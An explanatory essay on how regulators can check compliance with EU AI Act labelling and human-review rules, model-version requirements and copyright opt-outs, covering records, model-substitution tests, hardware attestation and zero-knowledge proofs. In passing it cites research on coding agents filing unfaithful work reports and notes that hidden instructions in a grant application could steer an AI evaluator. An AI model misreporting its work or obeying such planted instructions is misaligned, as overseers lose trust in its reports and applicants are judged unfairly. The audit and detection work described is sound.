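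Structured statements also let outsiders search for contradictions in a company's reporting. Nobody could have compared X's moderation entries with its transparency report if X had explained each decision only to the user concerned. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, and Tessa and colleagues say X's lack of transparency was one of the reasons. Yet X's entries had hardly changed by October 2024, so exposing the contradiction was not enough to make the company correct it.

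A search can find something only if the statement is specific enough to be false, which "Complied with applicable policies" rarely is. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, found that even instructions of the same kind differ sharply in whether anyone can verify them. An observer can check whether an agent ran the tests before it saved its changes, but would struggle to check whether it "kept the code simple". The study recommends judging each instruction separately, which for a compliance statement means making one claim per rule.

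The search also needs something to compare the statement with. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that splits an agent's report into checkable claims and compares each with the record of the work that came before the report. Such a comparison is much stronger if someone other than the agent kept the record.

An agent can't pay a fine, so its claim to have followed a rule matters legally only if the person or company operating it adopts the claim or is liable for it. A law must also penalise the false statement, or the statement must help to prove a breach. Otherwise, an operator risks little by setting every field to "true". Pressure to keep good records can also make them less accurate. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues in which most of those who saw a change in their organisation called it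 positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing of records, classified events favourably or falsified entries.

For the town-vote article, the regulator would learn little from `human_reviewed: true`. A more useful record would include the editor's name, the start and end times of the review, a hash of the text the editor saw, and a list of the changes. The regulator could use the hash to check whether the site published the version the editor reviewed. If the times showed that the same editor had signed off sixty articles in ten minutes, the regulator could ask that editor about a specific contradiction.

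## Evidence that can show whether a rule was followed

To check whether someone followed a rule, a regulator has to know which facts would amount to a breach and who holds the evidence. Sometimes the AI output is enough, but more often the evidence is in a company's records, on its servers or in the memory of its staff.

| Rule | What the output shows | What else a regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
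| Providers must mark outputs (Article 50(2)) | Whether this file has a readable mark | Which system made the file and when; whether an exclusion applies; a known-origin test on many outputs |
| Deployers must label deepfakes (Article 50(4)) | Whether the published page has a label, and perhaps a mark that points to AI | Who generated the content and when; whether people would take it for real |
| Human-reviewed text needs no label (Article 50(4)) | At most, that an AI system took part | Evidence of the review, of who holds editorial responsibility, and of any AI changes after approval |
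| Nobody may make or share certain content, such as intimate images without consent | Often the banned content itself | The identity and consent of the person shown; who made and shared it; tests of the provider's safeguards |
| An operator may use only an approved model version | Perhaps a version number in the metadata; answers that fit the approved model or don't | Deployment logs, or an attestation that identifies the model |
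| Developers must respect copyright opt-outs in training | Occasionally a passage copied from a protected work | Dated records of what the developer collected and from where; the opt-out as it stood that day; any licence |

When the content itself is banned, the file provides most of the evidence, and a mark only helps to trace the AI system that produced it. Labelling the content is not a defence. The European Commission (2026) notes in its Guidelines that the duty to label deepfakes does not permit anyone to create or spread deepfakes that other laws prohibit, such as misleading advertisements.

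A model's output proves very little about whether its developer followed copyright rules. EU law lets authors and publishers opt their works out of text and data mining, and the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. If a model reproduces a page of a novel word for word, the novel was probably in its training data. But the developer may have copied it before the author opted out, may have a licence, or may have collected it from another website that carried no opt-out. Only the developer's collection records can show which, if any, of these explanations applies.

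### What counts as human review

The exemption for reviewed text depends on what people in the newsroom did. According to the European Commission, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text and at least checks its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance, and uses that authority.

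A spell-check, an automated review, a quick approval or the mere existence of an editorial policy does not count. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, a second AI system reviews and edits a publisher's articles, while a human editor makes only a superficial grammar check.

The exemption no longer applies if an AI system changes the substance of the text after the editor has signed it off. A news site could lose the exemption without noticing, for instance if its publishing software then rewrites introductions to attract search traffic.

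The exemption also requires editorial responsibility, which means that a person or company must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission wants their identity and contact details to be easy to find. A monitor can look for these details on the site, which makes this the only part of the exemption that outsiders can partly check.

### The records that Commitment 4 requires

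Under Commitment 4 in the deployer section of the Code, media companies that already follow editorial standards under media law may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy on file that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility and outlines the staff and measures they use to review texts before publication. Bontcheva and colleagues add that signatories do not have to document the review of each text.

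A policy alone does not satisfy the Guidelines, but it is all that the Code requires a signatory to keep. A site could fully comply with Commitment 4, review every article properly, and still have no record to prove it reviewed the article about the vote.

The drafters did not require a record of every review because it would burden a small newsroom and could reveal journalists' sources, which the commitment expressly protects. Signatories may record more, and a site that plans to rely on the exemption would be wise to do so, because the Commission refers to deployers *demonstrating* that they meet the conditions.

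The Code's other deployer commitments produce some evidence about labels. Signatories document how they label content, with real examples, and those that regularly publish deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest must have a process for finding missing labels where appropriate. They must also correct labels without undue delay when they receive a substantiated report. If a resident had written to the site about the picture of the town hall, the regulator could establish when the site learned of the problem and how it responded. Those facts are relevant to whether a breach was deliberate and how long it lasted, both of which affect the fine.

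### Deciding the town-vote case

The picture is the easier part of the case because the exemption for human review covers only text, so it doesn't matter whether an editor approved the picture. Suppose the site hands over the original file, and a trusted manifest records that the image app generated it. The app came out in September 2026, so the picture cannot predate the duty to label. The page has no label, so if residents would take the scene for a photograph, the site has very probably broken Article 50(4).

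The site cannot rely on the lighter rules for satire and fiction, since the European Commission excludes news reporting from them. The regulator still has to confirm that the site itself used the app. If the site bought the finished picture from an agency, the agency may be the deployer.

The article is harder to judge, although its subject clearly falls under the rule. The Commission's examples include an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision. If a detector finds a watermark and the error rate is low enough to trust the result, the regulator can conclude that an AI system was involved. Whether the missing label is a breach still depends on what happened between the draft and publication.

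| What the records and staff show | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| The editor checked the figures and the ballot question against the council's documents, and the publisher takes legal responsibility | Yes, so the article needs no label |
| The editor corrected the spelling and published the article | No |
| The editor checked the facts, but an AI tool then rewrote two paragraphs | No, unless someone reviewed the new version |
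| A volunteer checked the facts, but nobody holds legal responsibility for what the site publishes | No |
| The site has a review policy, but no record of this article, and nobody remembers it | The site has not shown that it does |

The detector could return the same result in all five cases.

The most useful records would be the revision history in the site's publishing software, the editor's notes, and any messages to the council. The regulator could also ask the editor how they verified a particular figure, then ask the person the editor names the same question. If the revision history shows that someone pasted in the text at 9:02 and published it at 9:04, it is very unlikely that anyone checked the facts in between. Unchanged text is weaker evidence that nobody checked, because a careful editor may find nothing to correct.

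### Testing which model gave an answer

Technical evidence can show more about whether a rule was followed when the rule concerns software, such as a requirement to use only an approved model version. Suppose a council may use only a version that its auditors have tested, and it buys access through a reseller. The reseller could save money by sending the council's requests to a cheaper model.

Asking a model to identify itself doesn't reliably show which model it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, usually got other models to identify themselves as Meta's Llama by instructing them to. They also trained software to recognise models by their writing. Earlier research had used this method to tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, but their software did no better than guessing when it had to tell a model from a compressed copy of itself.

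Short answers can reveal more than long ones about which model produced them. When asked to pick a random number, language models choose some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to test whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to. The test puts five such questions to the reseller 50 times each and compares the replies with 1,000 replies per question from a trusted source, usually the developer's own service.

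Suppose the answer is 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies from the approved model, but in only 15 of 50 from the reseller's model. If both were the same model, a gap at least this large would occur about three times in 100,000. The test then combines the results from all five questions, so a large difference on one question still counts even if the others show none.

The researchers tried every pairing of 16 models. They report detailed results for four of the models that a reseller might claim to offer, and the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for each. One audit cost less than five US cents, plus up to 96 cents to collect the reference answers, which an auditor can reuse.

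The result is harder to interpret than to obtain, because a reseller may be running the right model with different settings or hidden instructions. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish these from a substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured this problem with another test, which flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small changes in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. But it also flagged 61% of the cases in which the same model had only been set to reason for longer or shorter.

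A dishonest reseller might recognise the test questions and send only those to the approved model. The test also needs a trusted source of reference answers. If the council suspects the developer itself, the auditors may have no such source unless they can run the model on their own machines.

### How hardware attestation works

An attestation can identify the model directly. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for cases where a provider won't share its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and an auditor won't share its test questions:

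1. The secure environment starts from a software image that anyone can inspect, and creates a new pair of encryption keys.
2. The chip *measures* the software by computing a hash of the firmware and the loaded image. It signs this measurement and the new public key with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip.
3. The provider and the auditor compare the measurement with the one they expect and check the chip's signature. If both are right, they send the model and the test in encrypted form.
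4. The environment runs the test and signs a record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. This record goes into a public log.
5. Later, a user sends a prompt to a secure environment that holds the model. The environment checks the model's hash against the log, then returns the answer with a signed record of the model, prompt, answer and audit score.

A regulator could use the last record to establish that a particular model gave a particular answer and to find that same model's audit score.

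The researchers tested the procedure on Amazon's cloud service with a compressed Llama model of eight billion parameters (individual weights). Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the secure environment, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without it, and $0.12 on a graphics processor, or GPU. The secure environment was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for ordinary processors *without* the secure environment.)

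Some newer GPUs have their own secure environments, which slow the model much less. When Cai and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one, the protection reduced output by less than 3% with 64 requests at once, and by 15% with a single request. The wait for the first token rose by 9% to 16%. This test used one small model on one GPU. The largest models need many GPUs working together, and Schnabl and colleagues said in 2025 that the secure environments did not support this.

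Everyone involved also has to trust the company that made the chip, and researchers have found several ways to attack such environments. Running the audit on chips from different vendors would let each party rely on the one it trusts, but a flaw in any one of those chips could then leak the model.

Compressing the model creates a further problem because it can change how the model performs. The procedure can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, and Schnabl and colleagues want to let the provider deploy the original based on the compressed model's audit. In their test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the original. Part of the gap came from a setting other than compression, but a regulator should not assume that a safety score for one version applies to the other.

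### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a model's answer mathematically instead of trusting the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the model's weights that ties the provider to those weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider can then prove that the committed weights give that answer when applied to the prompt.

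*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why such a proof is quick to check. A language model's work is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. With a method called sumcheck, a verifier can check a sum of 2^*n* terms in *n* rounds, so a sum with a billion terms needs only about 30. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the provider has to reply with a simple formula that fits its previous reply. A provider that started from a wrong total would almost certainly fail to keep its replies consistent.

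The provider still has to process every term and every intermediate value, so it does nearly all the computation. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. For a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to produce the proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

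In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. They have since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM. At Sable's rates, a proof for 2,048 tokens would take roughly 30 to 50 seconds. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and a company with a secret model would insist on hiding the weights, which Sable does not yet do.

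### Proving only a sample

A provider can save more time by proving randomly chosen parts of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divided a small model's work into 47 pieces. It always proved two of them, and proving five of the other 45 at random took 22% as long as proving everything. If a provider faked one of those 45 pieces, the sample would include it 11% of the time. If the provider faked 22 of them, the sample would include at least one about 97% of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a provider that swaps the whole model than one that tampers with a single step.

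Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, applies sampling to commercial chatbots. His commitment covers the hidden instructions and number formats as well as the weights, so a provider could not quietly change those either. If a share σ of the work is wrong, *k* random checks all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)^*k*

With σ = 0.5 and 105 checks, a cheating provider's chance of passing is 2^−105, so small that the provider could not expect to succeed even with repeated attempts. But the guarantee begins only at the chosen σ, so at the default of 0.5 a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. Lowering σ to 0.1 requires 691 checks for the same protection and about 6.6 times as much work for the proof.

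Song considers the default adequate because the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect most of the work. A regulator concerned about one altered sentence would need a stricter setting. The system also requires a lot of computation. Song measured 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

For now, the choice between methods depends on how often someone has to check and whether the parties trust the chip's maker. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for on-request audits where the parties want to rely on cryptography alone. It recommends sampling for a constant stream of outputs, and secure hardware where the parties trust it.

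### Proofs about training data

Similar proofs could in principle help show whether a developer honored copyright opt-outs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer publishes hashes of its training data and weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then submit a program, such as a search for a certain author's books, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct, without seeing the data. The developer must still reveal the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together.

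Proving how a large model was trained currently takes too long to be practical. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of light fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts only a small add-on to an existing model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, and training a large model from scratch takes a great many steps that each require more computation.

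Even if the proof were free, it would leave much of the copyright question unanswered. If the search found the author's novel, the auditor would still need to know where the developer got it and whether the opt-out applied that day. A search that found nothing could have missed a translation or a slightly altered copy that the program was not written to recognise.

### What the specification leaves out

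Attestations and zero-knowledge proofs show that a specified computation ran. They don't show that the specification captures the rule.

The maker of an image app could prove that it ran its watermarking program on every picture. That proof would still be valid if the watermark disappeared when a news site resized the picture, but the app might not comply with Article 50(2), which requires outputs to be detectable.

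The same difficulty arises when a rule uses a broad word such as "fair". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called Confidential-PROFITT, which can prove that a developer trained a simple decision model under a fairness constraint without revealing the model or the data. The constraint depends on a mathematical definition of fairness, and a court might prefer a different definition.

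A correct program can also receive bad input. If an AI system evaluates grant applications, an applicant could hide instructions in an application. An attestation would still confirm that the approved model had assessed that application, including the hidden instructions.

These methods are best suited to checking the approved-version rule, because that rule names a piece of software. They are least suited to checking human review, because no chip can measure whether the editor read a text. The news site's software could prove only that somebody with the editor's key had approved a text with a certain hash.

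### Inspections and logs

A regulator needs documents and conversations to establish facts about people. The European Commission cites Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, and the AI Act as the sources of the authorities' powers. The Regulation lets authorities demand documents and technical information, enter business premises, inspect without warning, and obtain samples under a cover identity. The AI Act lets authorities use these powers on deployers, such as the news site, and lets them inspect and take samples remotely.

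The cover identity is useful for known-origin tests because a provider that recognised the authority's account could mark those outputs more carefully than usual. The Regulation's list does not mention interviews, so national law determines whether the site's editor must answer questions.

The AI Act requires more records from high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Under the 2026 amendment, these duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Authorities will also have access to the training data and, if documents and tests have proved insufficient, to the source code.

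The logging rules are strictest for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. By law, those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The log can show who was responsible for checking a match, but not how carefully they checked it. The Code does not require publishers to keep a record of each human check.

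None of this would help much with the town-vote article. The Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but a general writing assistant does not become high-risk just because a journalist uses it to report on a vote.

### Why auditors ask for more than queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors deeper access. An auditor who can only send queries may miss rare failures that those queries don't trigger, and can't tell which part of a system caused a failure. With access to the weights, auditors can search for failures much more efficiently, and with documents and training data they can find out how a failure arose.

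Queries have become more powerful since then. An auditor can now detect a changed model for a few cents, when the main alternative used to be a long benchmark. But the test's main limit is that it reveals a difference without its cause, which supports Casper's argument. An auditor with the reseller's logs would find the cause in minutes, while thousands more queries might not reveal it.

Companies object that deeper access endangers privacy. Chat logs contain whatever users typed, and a newsroom's messages may identify confidential sources. These risks are a good reason to limit requests, but not to refuse them all. In the town-vote case, the regulator needs one article's revision history and an account of how the site checked the article. The site can black out sources' names.

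Trade secrets are a stronger objection for AI companies, because a leaked copy of the weights could destroy much of a model's value. Casper and colleagues suggested secure facilities, confidentiality agreements and technical restrictions on what auditors can take away. Schnabl and colleagues went further with an audit procedure that hides the weights from the auditor and the questions from the provider. Some risk remains, because anyone who can query a model may be able to extract some information about it from the answers.

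The hardest objection to answer is the amount of work involved. No authority can interview the editors of every local news site in its country, and small publishers can't spend days on each request. Automated queries can reduce the number of sites an authority has to question. For example, it could check 20 articles from each site and send questions only to sites with several flagged articles and no labels. This would miss some offenders and trouble some innocent sites, but the innocent ones should be able to reply quickly if they kept a note of who checked each article and how.
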